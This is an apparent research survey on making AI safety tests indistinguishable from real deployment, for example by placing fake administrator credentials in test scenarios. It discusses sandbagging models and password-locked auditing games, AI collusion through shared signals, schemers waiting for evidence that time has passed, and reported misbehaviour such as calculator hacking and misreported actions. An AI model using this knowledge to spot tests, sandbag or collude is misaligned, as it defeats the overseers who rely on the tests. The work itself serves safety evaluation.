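People may also know things that the model can't. A red-team member might recognise a proxy test because it uses a software package that the company abandoned yesterday, long after the model's training data ends. Testers could have the red team explain its reasoning to a judge, who tells it to ignore evidence the model could not have. But people find it hard to ignore something they have already noticed, and testers can't give a classifier such an instruction. If every deployment has the new version of a package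 and every test has the old one, the classifier will learn to rely on that difference.

Differences between the red team's situation and the model's matter only when they help the model. After release, the model can look for signs that it has been in use for some time, such as the accumulated effects of its own work. A red team working before release can't find these signs because they don't exist yet. The first real conversation may look just like the last test, but these signs may make one a year later look different.

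### Fine-tuning on true labels

Fine-tuning the classifier is also the proposal's defence against sandbagging. The testers know where each transcript came from, so they can repeatedly adjust the model's weights to bring its output closer to the true label. This does not depend on the model choosing to answer well. If the model represents the difference between tests and deployments but doesn't report it, training can connect that representation to the answer. To prevent this, the model would have to make its internal computations unusable by training, which the researchers think is unlikely at expert level. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also holds that supervised fine-tuning already elicits hidden abilities when testers have access to a model's weights.

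Reinforcement learning is less dependable because it can strengthen only what the model produces. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, to write subtly faulty code whenever a task used a software library common in safety tests. Its code then passed about 20% of the checks on those tasks, compared with about 65% for the original model. Reinforcement learning failed to restore its performance because the model rarely produced good code that could be rewarded. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions restored its performance in about 100 steps, even though the solutions came from a smaller model.

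On four-option biology questions, a version of the model trained to answer wrongly improved from 25% to more than 50% accuracy under reinforcement learning, but a version trained to pick the shortest answer did not improve. A model that called every transcript real would be following a similarly rigid rule, so rewarding it when it happened to be right might teach it nothing. Jang and colleagues describe the success of supervised fine-tuning as encouraging but expected, because they had created the underperformance through narrow training.

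### The sandbagging auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a more adversarial test of methods against sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a particular password. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could fine-tune them.

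| Model | What it was | Suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

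The investigators classified one model correctly before training and two after it. Their percentages are probably exaggerated, because to win, they had to give each sandbagger at least 90% and each benign model at most 50%, but their verdicts were still poor. In the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The other team had trained Cedar, which was based on Llama 3.3 70B, to imitate a much smaller Llama model, so its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. Yew was that smaller model, and the investigators found it suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

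Probes for deception did better than reading transcripts, and gave Cedar clearly raised scores. But they also responded to harmless habits such as Baobab's double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

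Training worked much better as a remedy. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task fully restored both sandbaggers' performance on that task. It raised Cedar above the level it reached with its password, and raised Oak by about 35 percentage points on the hacking exercises, compared with 13 from the password. The investigators had run out of time to train Oak on those exercises, so they learned this only afterwards. The same training also improved some benign models, including Baobab by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

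To set an upper limit on discrimination, testers only need to know how well a model can tell tests from deployments after training, whether or not it was hiding the ability before. If training adds an ability the model never had, the limit is just too cautious. Correct demonstrations are also easy to get because the testers know where every transcript came from, whereas open-ended research may have no correct answer to train on.

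Oak shows how this could still go wrong. Training it on other tasks barely improved its performance on the hacking exercises, whereas Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, improved on nearly everything after training on almost any one task. Training both models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either. Testers have true labels only for tests and for deployments that they can safely stage or have already observed. If a model hid its ability to tell tests from deployments only when it saw a takeover option, it might behave like Oak. Training could then reveal everything it could detect in the harmless transcripts without revealing what it could detect when offered a chance to take over. Proxy deployments with real access should reduce this risk because they more closely resemble real takeover opportunities.

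Real sandbaggers may also be harder to fix than these. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might adapt to attempts to elicit its full ability, unlike one with a built-in password. Both of their sandbaggers also came from the same Llama model. But a model that has to reason in order to sandbag may be easier to catch, particularly if it reasons in writing.

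### Arguing from inability

An upper limit on how well a model can tell fake takeover options from real ones would support an argument from inability, namely that the model can't cause a certain harm, whatever its motives, because it lacks an ability the harm requires. Phuong and colleagues argue more broadly that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances that it can use. Showing that a model lacks either would then be enough to rule out severe harm from scheming.

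In each of their eleven tests of situational awareness, the model works on a simulated user's computer, where an unexplained restriction blocks its task. In one, the model needs a database, but a setting has disabled the tool that reads it. In another, its configuration file limits how much it can write at a time. A model passes a test if it finds and removes the restriction in at least 20% of 50 attempts. The argument holds as long as the model passes fewer than nine of the eleven tests, or fewer than four of five tests of stealth.

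Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model from 2025, did best on situational awareness, passing three of the eleven tests. It turned the database tool back on in 70% of attempts, gained access to a blocked directory in 78% and retrieved information from its own logs in 34%. Four of the eleven tests were not solved even once by any of the seven models tested. The best score on stealth was two of five tests. Phuong and colleagues concluded that these models did not pose severe risks from scheming. They acknowledged that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, though lowering the pass mark to 10% would have added only one test to the best score.

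Phuong and colleagues took no measures against sandbagging, however, and used only prompts to bring out the models' abilities. One possible defence of this approach is that a model needs situational awareness to see any reason to hide that awareness, so developers who test every generation should see scores rise before any model can fake a low one. That is plausible if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, but much less so after a large jump. Phuong and colleagues apply their argument only to the models they tested and those models' immediate successors, so it doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

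The low scores may also have been easy to raise. The models succeeded far more often when the researchers told them about the relevant configuration settings. They could make the changes but often didn't look for the obstacle, and further training might teach them to do so quite quickly.

The more basic problem for fake takeover options is that none of the eleven tests measures whether a model can tell a staged environment from a real one. A model can miss a disabled tool and still notice that the company it works for doesn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only two of the tests, yet in the study by Needham and colleagues it separated agentic tests from real agentic work with an AUC of 0.95.

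## Rewriting test scenarios until the model no longer detects them

Once testers know which fakes a model can spot, they can find out what gives those fakes away and change it. Suppose they want to know whether a coding agent would misuse access that nobody meant it to have. They ask it to repair a failing backup script, and they leave a file in the project that seems to hold administrator credentials for the company's whole cloud system but opens only a dummy server. In the first draft of the scenario, a comment in the file says nobody monitors the account, an e-mail in the project folder warns that the company will shut the agent down that evening, and every file in the project has the same creation time.

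A model that finds stray credentials is still far from having a takeover option, though the credentials could be a step towards one. Models also find stray credentials in ordinary work, so testers have some chance of finding real cases to compare with their fakes.

### Changing one feature at a time

The testers start by scoring the draft, for example by asking the model in several wordings whether the transcript comes from a test. They then remove or replace one feature, change nothing else, and score the draft again. The figures below are invented to show what the results might look like.

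| Version | Share of "test" answers |
|---|---|
| First draft | 95% |
| Without the comment about monitoring | 94% |
| Without the shutdown e-mail | 93% |
| Without either | 70% |
| Without either, and with varied file dates | 50% |
| The same, with a harmless read-only password instead of the administrator credentials | 20% |
| Real coding sessions | 15% |

Removing only the comment or only the e-mail barely helps, because the model can still detect the test from the other one. Testers who tried only single changes would wrongly conclude that neither feature mattered. They also need to try combinations of changes, or start from an ordinary session and add suspicious features to it. Four features that can each be present or absent give 16 versions, and ten give 1,024, so testers usually have to guess which combinations are worth trying.

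Researchers also need to compare each edit with a neutral rewording of the same passage. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that neutral paraphrases made some models better at recognising tests and others worse. An edit that makes a test harder for one model to recognise may therefore make it easier for another.

A scenario feature can make a model more suspicious without changing how it behaves. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* built scenarios in which a model helps with AI research, and varied four things separately: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model, and whether a user was present. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was generally more suspicious when the research would change it, but removing this feature had no overall effect on how often models refused. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of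 the research. Testers therefore have to measure detection and behaviour separately after each edit.

### What gives a test away

Ivanov and Kadochnikov (2025), in *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, looked for what gave away a set of scheming tests from Apollo Research. In these tests, an agent learns from an internal memo that management's goal conflicts with its own, and finds a file that would let it switch off the system monitoring it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave these scenarios a 0.90 to 0.98 probability of being tests, compared with mostly 0.1 to 0.35 for the researchers' own real prompts.

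In its reasoning, the model mentioned the contradiction between its instructions 97% of the time, threats against the AI 89% of the time, and monitoring tools or other suspicious technical details 83% of the time. It mentioned the artificial arrangement of embedded documents and e-mails 74% of the time. These reasons are useful for deciding what to edit, but the model may have come up with them after reaching its verdict.

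Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used a more direct method on two small open models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium. They started with a blank input, turned it into the real prompt in 50 small steps, and measured at each step how much every token pushed the model towards answering "evaluation" rather than "deployment". They then added up each token's effect across the steps. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total effect in Phi-3 Mini, but only about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium, so changing a few words would help less in the larger model.

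Singh and Chaudhary then took 200 prompts that models had recognised as tests and had a language model replace the test-like phrases with ones typical of real use. Across six models, this changed the classification 48% of the time on average. It worked less well on Phi-3 Medium (48.0%) than on Phi-3 Mini (59.5%), but in the Gemma 3 family it worked best on the middle of three sizes. All six are far smaller than leading models, on which Singh and Chaudhary suspect that editing prompts would work less well.

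Researchers at UK AISI separate clues in the environment, such as implausible replies from a tool, from clues in the task itself. In the credentials example, the identical file dates are an environment clue and the administrator access is a task clue. The researchers rebuilt the tools and instructions of the coding agent Claude Code and used them to stage ordinary coding tasks. The best model told these from real sessions only 62% of the time. But models recognised the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research, often because the stakes were unusually high.

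In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested a scenario in which a model can prevent its own shutdown. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one staged and one real, and measured the realism win rate, which is how often the judge picked the staged one as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge was guessing. The original scenario scored close to 0%, even with real system prompts, tools and code. Rewriting its story raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts, tools and code to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

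A model may suspect a test because of the prompt rather than the task. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (2026), Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues placed honeypots in Google's alignment-research code and found that Gemini models rarely suspected a test. When they did, the cause was usually a prompt that encouraged them to pursue goals or think about their situation. Testers can remove that encouragement if the test doesn't need it.

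Suspicion caused by high stakes may matter less than it seems, because real situations with the same stakes would also cause it. Kissane and colleagues found that their judge considered real chats containing harmful requests less realistic than real coding sessions. If testers compare their fakes only with ordinary work, they will overestimate how well the model can tell the fakes from equally tempting real situations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore used a comparison set of 30 real sessions, 10 of which contained misbehaviour, so that a judge couldn't treat misbehaviour as the sign of a test.

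The right comparison for the credentials scenario is real sessions in which an agent found real credentials. If the model also labelled half of those sessions as tests, the 50% score in the table would be no cause for concern. Testers have no records of real takeover options, so they can't tell how much of a model's suspicion of a fake option would also apply to a real one.

### Fooling the detector but not the model

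A model may still recognise a scenario as a test after it has been edited to get past a detector. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) automated the editing with a probe that Nguyen and colleagues had released. They started with 371 role-play prompts that put a character in a position to lie. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions meant to sound like a real user, and the researchers kept the one that the probe scored as most realistic, or the original if none scored higher.

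After rewriting, the mean probe score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, and the share of prompts above the threshold for real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. The probe still classified nearly three quarters of the prompts as tests. Random changes to the wording left the share at 15.1%, which suggests that the deliberate rewriting had an effect. But the probe that scored the results was also used to select the rewrites, while the random changes were not selected this way.

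Picking the rewrite with the highest score tends to favour those the probe has scored too high. Suppose each score is the sum of how real the rewrite seems to the model, with variance V, and an independent error, with variance E, and that both follow a bell curve. On average, the best of seven rewrites will score about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, but only V/(V + E) of that gain will come from seeming more real to the model. If V and E are equal, half the gain is error. Generating more rewrites raises the highest score but does not change this proportion.

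Testers should check the finished scenario with a detector they did not use during editing. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, on average it will measure only the real drop in detectability. Another probe trained on the same texts would be a poor check because it probably shares many of the first one's errors. If the testers edited the credentials scenario by asking the model for its verdict, they could check it with a classifier fine-tuned on correctly labelled transcripts and with a probe of the model's activations. If the scenario fails and they edit it again, they need a new detector for the next check, because the failed check has now guided their changes.

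*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* shows why testers need a separate check. Probes still distinguished tests from real use after rewrites had stopped the models from telling them apart in their own answers. Testers who relied on those answers would have thought the rewrites had worked.

A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's improvements to Petri, its open-source tool for automated audits. In a Petri audit, an auditor model follows a short set of instructions for each scenario and simulates the user and environment of the model under test. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic's researchers also revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, cutting phrases that drew attention to a lack of oversight, and making opportunities to misbehave appear later and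 less conspicuously.

The researchers tested both changes on ten models, using two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the median relative drop in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the revised scenarios alone, and 47.3% with both. A model that had voiced suspicion in 20% of audits would do so in about 10.5% after a 47.3% drop. But the researchers had made their changes by looking for remarks about being tested, and they measured the drop in those same remarks. They expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

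### Losing the temptation

A rewrite can also make a scenario more convincing by removing what it was supposed to test. In the credentials example, replacing the administrator credentials with a harmless password lowers the score more than any other single change. The scenario becomes much more convincing, but it no longer tests whether the model would steal something valuable.

To make their scheming tests harder to detect, Ivanov and Kadochnikov gave Claude's reasons for suspicion to an editor model, which rewrote the scenario while keeping the conflict between the agent's goal and the user's. They then scored the result. The first rewrites made no difference. After three to five rounds, the scenarios had changed so much that they barely worked as tests, and Claude still rated them between 0.90 and 0.98.

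The researchers then tried broader changes, including padding the prompts to about four times their length, changing the user's goals halfway through, softening the dilemma, and adding jargon and typos. All of these changes, together with two rounds of rewriting, lowered the probability to between 0.80 and 0.90. Further rounds lowered it to about 0.75, but by then the scenarios were unusable. When they stopped asking the editor to preserve the conflict, Claude no longer thought the scenario was a test.

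The fall to between 0.80 and 0.90 may understate the improvement. A commenter who had done similar work reported that recent Claude models tended to give scores of either 0.7 to 0.9 or 0.1 to 0.3, so a scenario could improve considerably before its score dropped. Kissane and colleagues also found that ratings of individual transcripts clustered at a few values, which is one reason they prefer comparing transcripts in pairs.

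The model can also fail to notice a temptation that remains in the scenario. After the changes to Petri, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the less obvious opportunities. A developer who looked only at the totals might have mistaken this for better behaviour. In the credentials test, testers should check whether the agent opened the file and understood what the credentials were for, and should not count runs where it didn't do both as evidence of restraint.

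Testers can also try each rewrite on a model they expect to misbehave. Anthropic recommends including older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet when drafting scenarios, because they take opportunities to misbehave more readily. If such a model took the credentials in the first draft but leaves them alone in the rewrite, the rewrite has probably removed the temptation.

Rewriting changed Xiong and colleagues' results by altering the model's role. The table shows how models answered the 371 prompts before and after rewriting.

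| Model | Deceptive | Honest | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 350 → 204 | 21 → 83 | 0 → 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 → 204 | 23 → 72 | 12 → 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 205 → 97 | 24 → 141 | 142 → 133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 234 → 147 | 54 → 73 | 82 → 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 342 → 258 | 21 → 50 | 7 → 62 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 291 → 281 | 49 → 54 | 31 → 36 |

On average, deceptive answers fell by 25.5 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by nearly 13. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to deceive when they think they are being tested, which is the opposite of what a scheming model would do. If that is right, the original prompts made the models look more deceptive than they are.

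However, their examples suggest a simpler explanation. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. Claude stays in character and invents technical problems. In the rewrite, a user who has missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommends honesty. The researchers checked all 371 rewrites by hand to confirm that they kept the original intent, but speaking a character's lines is a different task from giving someone advice. A model that didn't suspect a test could easily invent excuses in the first case and recommend honesty in the second, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from realism.

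### The generator-and-discriminator game

Editing by hand is slow, and people are unlikely to outwit a system much more intelligent than they are. Carlsmith suggests instead having one AI system, the generator, make the most realistic fakes it can while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real inputs. As the discriminator improves, it exposes flaws that the generator can fix. In terms of the advantage bound, the generator tries to minimise the largest advantage the discriminator can achieve.

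*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes a Petri-based setup close to this game. In the main version, each turn of an audit follows this procedure.

1. The auditor drafts four possible next moves, such as a message from the user or the output of a tool.
2. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft and explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises it, and a copy of the tested model chooses between the old and new versions. This happens twice for each draft.
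3. The four surviving drafts meet in a knockout tournament, again with a copy of the tested model as the judge, and the audit continues with the winner.

This raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. If a judge ranks transcripts consistently, its AUC is 1 minus the win rate. Opus 4.8 therefore still had an AUC of about 0.93 after the improvement, which implies an advantage of at least 0.63. The audits were still far from undetectable, particularly for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

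Unrealistic tasks don't account for all of the remaining gap. The researchers also staged audits that began with the first message of a real coding session, and compared each audit with that session. With the task the same in both, the best single technique still left the win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

More rounds of criticism produced the largest gains in realism, while drafting more alternatives without criticism barely helped. But the extra rounds also made the audits drift from their intended subject. A 0-to-1 rating of how well the audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and less for the other models. GPT-5.5's criticisms took the purpose of the test into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When the researchers had Opus 4.8 write the criticisms instead, the audits of GPT-5.5 stayed on their subject much better.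 The gains in realism also held among audits that had followed their instructions, so drift does not fully explain them.

The more realistic audits also produced different misbehaviour. The original audits of Sonnet 4.6 tended to make the harm explicit, and the model refused. When the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer, the model often complied, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less than before. In the original audits, it had often taken drastic steps, such as e-mailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and could reach nobody. The realistic audits no longer put it in that position. Rewriting a scenario may therefore change the rate of misbehaviour by changing the situation the model faces, as well as by changing whether the model believes the scenario is real.

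The auditor in these experiments searches for good moves during each audit but does not learn from one audit to the next. Researchers could also train a generator, rewarding it whenever the discriminator fails. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator this way to write false answers that a detector will miss. If the only reward is for escaping detection, the generator can simply write true answers, so the researchers penalise answers that contain no falsehood. A generator of fake takeover options could similarly escape detection by writing scenarios with nothing to take over. It would need a separate reward for keeping the temptation, and someone would have to check that the temptation was still there.

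### Collusion between the two AIs

The game works only if the discriminator tries to tell fakes from real sessions. Suppose the generator names the backup server after a river in every fake credentials scenario, and the discriminator notices but pretends it can't tell the difference. The testers see that it does no better than guessing and conclude that their fakes are indistinguishable from real sessions. The tested model then leaves the credentials alone whenever the server is named after a river, and treats any other name as a sign the credentials may be real.

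The two AIs might not need to exchange messages to do this. Copies of the same model might settle on the same signal because each could predict what the other would choose. In the Petri experiments, copies of the tested model wrote the criticisms and chose the winning drafts, and for Sonnet 4.6 the auditor was the same model too. The researchers acknowledge that this could allow collusion, which they did not investigate. They saw no sign of it, and they expect that any collusion could be discovered in current models and those that follow soon.

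Carlsmith notes that the generator may not need to be the kind of agent testers worry about. A weaker model that testers trust would have less reason to collude, though it might make less convincing fakes. Using models from different developers may help, but Carlsmith warns that AI systems with different goals could still cooperate if they all stood to gain from a takeover.

Fine-tuning the discriminator on correct labels is probably a better defence, as it is against sandbagging. A classifier can easily learn to spot a river's name that appears in every fake session and hardly any real ones. Fine-tuning is less effective if the signal is spread over many details, or if the testers have too few real sessions to train on.

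The model that rewrites a scenario might also leave a signal by accident. One commenter on Ivanov and Kadochnikov's work suggested that a model asked to disguise a test may have the idea of a test active while it writes, and that this could subtly affect its prose. Nobody has shown that this happens in rewritten scenarios, but the possibility is another reason to check them with a detector that did not help write them.

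### Inputs that are easier to check than to make

Even an honest generator may be unable to write a scenario that the model can't detect, because some evidence is much easier to check than to fake. An agent that finds administrator credentials can log in, look up a customer, and see whether the same customer appears in the billing records and the support e-mails. Each check is quick, but the testers must have made all three sources agree beforehand or invent a consistent answer on the spot. When Kissane and colleagues gave their auditor real code and tools, the judge flagged the staged sessions as "too clean" much less often, but found slightly more inconsistencies between tool results, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of.

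Testers can limit such checks by blocking the agent's access to outside systems, but this helps only if the agent will have the same restriction in real use. Otherwise, the block is itself a clue that the agent is being tested.

More money and better software could make these fakes more consistent, but they could not supply knowledge that the testers lack. Carlsmith gives the example of major technological progress since an AI's training, which may be quite easy for the AI to verify and much harder for anyone to fake. For instance, a computer can quickly check that two large primes multiply to a published number, but finding those primes from the number alone can be far beyond anyone's present abilities. If an AI one day sees the factors of a published number that nobody could factor when the AI was trained, it has good evidence that technology has advanced, because testers at that time could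 not have shown it those factors.

A scheming model could exploit this asymmetry by behaving well until it sees evidence of progress that its original testers could not have produced. Such evidence would show that time has passed, but not that the situation is real, because developers may still be testing the model by then and could build the same evidence into their fakes. People may also get better at preventing a takeover while the model waits. Carlsmith therefore doubts that a schemer could simply wait for proof that it is far in the future, though he still considers the asymmetry a problem for the method. A model that did wait would pass up earlier takeover options, and no fake that its developers could build today would reveal what it would do later.

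## Building tests from records of real use

Testers can start from a record of real use instead of an invented scenario, and change as little of it as possible. The typos, half-finished files and changes of mind are then real, so nobody has to imitate them. The smallest change is to swap the model. Testers take a conversation between a user and an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.

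OpenAI introduced this approach in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and published a larger study in mid-2026, in which it calls the method "deployment simulation".

### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the larger study, uses the following procedure.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the rest.
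2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model, acting as a grader, counts each known kind. Its share of the replies is the forecast for the new model after release.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and check the forecast.

Because the sample is random, the method can estimate how often users will encounter each kind of misbehaviour. Invented scenarios can't provide this estimate, since nobody knows how often they arise in real use. The researchers applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools and producing prohibited sexual content.

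The replays looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to make the traditional tests recognisable. The real conversations it misclassified were largely ones in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

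OpenAI concludes that models don't seem able to tell replays from real traffic, but the evidence is weaker than the matching percentages suggest. OpenAI tried only one way of asking the model, with one cutoff, and a classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples might separate the two groups better. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, so it had written every earlier reply in them. In a real test of a new model, its predecessor would have written those replies.

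### What the replays found

The study's main discovery was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic from the period, and the automated auditor would have found it in replays before release. But the researchers ran that audit afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common, so they describe the result as limited evidence that the auditor would catch other new kinds of misalignment.

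Some forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the rate after release was 207. Across all forecasts, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got it right in 7.

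However, the replays did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour better than that forecast but did no better on the overall score. They did best where behaviour had changed most, which is where developers most need a warning.

The worst forecast was also about calculator hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and there were 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, so that the conversations were no longer out of date. Most of the largest errors remained, so the replay software was the main cause. The researchers suspect that it ran the model differently from the system that serves users, and they have since fixed this. A test of takeover options can likewise miss nearly all misbehaviour involving a tool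 if it doesn't reproduce real conditions closely enough, even when the model doesn't suspect that it is being tested.

### Continuing sessions that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step may be to edit a file or send a network request. Testers can't let an unreleased model take these actions on live systems, and blocking them would show the model that it is being tested.

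OpenAI's solution was to have another model write the tools' responses. The researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI staff had run with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. The model simulating the tools could look up what happened in the original session and search a database of past tool calls and responses. It also had read-only access to network services and could run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session.

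A judge then saw the shared beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The researchers randomised the order of the endings, which matters because judges of this kind can favour whichever transcript comes second. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

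This is a much better result than any of the invented audits achieved, but the judge was GPT-5.4, an older model than the one under test, and it could only read finished transcripts, not run its own checks. The researchers note that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. An attempted takeover would probably be such a path. If GPT-5.4 never tried a set of stray credentials in the original session, the record does not contain the server's response, so the simulator has to invent one when realism matters most.

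Testers can also borrow pieces of real use without replaying a whole session. Kissane and colleagues gave an auditor real system prompts, tools and code for five scenarios in which a coding agent faces a test it cannot pass honestly. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the agent cheated about as often as before. In chats, reading examples from real users made the auditor's own messages hardly more realistic. This is a good reason to keep users' actual words where possible.

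Long recorded sessions may also bring out misbehaviour that short invented ones miss. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed clear signs of misreporting its work or similar faults in 5 of the original audits and 14 of the more realistic ones. In one case, the model reported sending an e-mail although it had no tool to send one. The original audits were too short and used too few tools for this to happen.

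### Takeover options are missing from the records

Random replay usually misses rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers would need about 30 million conversations, more than 20 times as many as OpenAI used.

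Takeover options are probably rarer than that in today's records. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* draws on SWE-Chat, a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions, and notes that even severe misbehaviour is rare in it. OpenAI's researchers suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the resulting bias. That would help with situations that are rare but present in the records, but not with an option that arises only because a new model is more capable or has more access than the recorded models.

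Testers must therefore search for unusual inputs or create them, and critics can then object that the result is cherry-picked. Roger (2025), in *Project*, proposes a way to make that objection precise. Roger argues that people who look for inputs that cause bad behaviour either allow any input, which mostly turns up attacks no ordinary user would attempt, or allow only inputs that seem natural. Nobody has a good definition of "natural", so there is no way to compare two searches or settle whether an example was fair.

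Judging inputs by how realistic they look does not solve this. A long agent session contains many timestamps precise to the millisecond, and someone searching through combinations of them might find one that triggers bad behaviour but looks ordinary. Requiring an input to be probable doesn't work either, because any particular set of timestamps is extremely improbable, including the ones in real sessions.

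Roger's solution is to limit how much testers may search. They first train a model to imitate the inputs of harmless users. This simulator takes a number called a random seed and always produces the same input for the same seed. If the tested model will receive N inputs after release, the testers may search only the inputs produced by seeds 1 to N. If the model misbehaves on a share p of these inputs, the search covers about N × p bad inputs, and real use will contain about as many. Finding one therefore suggests that something similar would have happened to a real user.

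Checking every seed would take a lot of computation, so Roger suggests using a separate seed for each half of an input. If N is a million, testers could allow 1,000 seeds for each half, which still gives a million combinations. They could generate the 1,000 openings, pick the ten most promising, and try 1,000 endings for each. That takes 11,000 half-length pieces of text instead of a million full inputs. In the general version, testers may change seeds at any point to steer the text, and each change counts towards the total.

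The "seeds" here are numbers, and the inputs come from a simulator rather than real transcripts. The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the simulator imitates real use, and Roger concedes that assuming a perfect simulator is somewhat unrealistic. A simulator trained on records that contain no takeover options would rarely produce one. If testers added one, the method could still measure how far they had to push the simulator away from what users normally write. The method also has an advantage over replay in long conversations, because the simulator simulates only the user and the surroundings, and the tested model writes all of its own replies.

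### Inserting an option into a real session

Suppose testers insert the administrator credentials from the backup-script example into an otherwise real record of a repair. The project's history has no entry for the new file, no other program uses the account, and no colleague has ever mentioned it, so a model that searches for the account's name will find nothing. The testers can add the missing traces, but the more they invent, the closer the session comes to the kind of artificial scenario they were trying to avoid.

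Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a test of how noticeable such additions are. In some audits, an investigator model continued real coding sessions by the company's staff, with working tools in an isolated computing environment. In others, the investigator invented the text from only a summary of a real session. Opus 4.8 easily told the invented sessions from 89 real ones, but had more trouble with the continued sessions.

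That comparison probably makes the continued sessions look more realistic than they are. They were almost entirely genuine text with a few invented turns at the end, and Anthropic acknowledges that the genuine text may have outweighed the invented turns when the model scored the whole transcript. A model's decision to use the credentials would depend mainly on whether the credentials seemed real. A more demanding test would compare sessions that contain an inserted temptation with the same sessions containing a harmless insertion of similar length, and ask the model to score only the inserted part.

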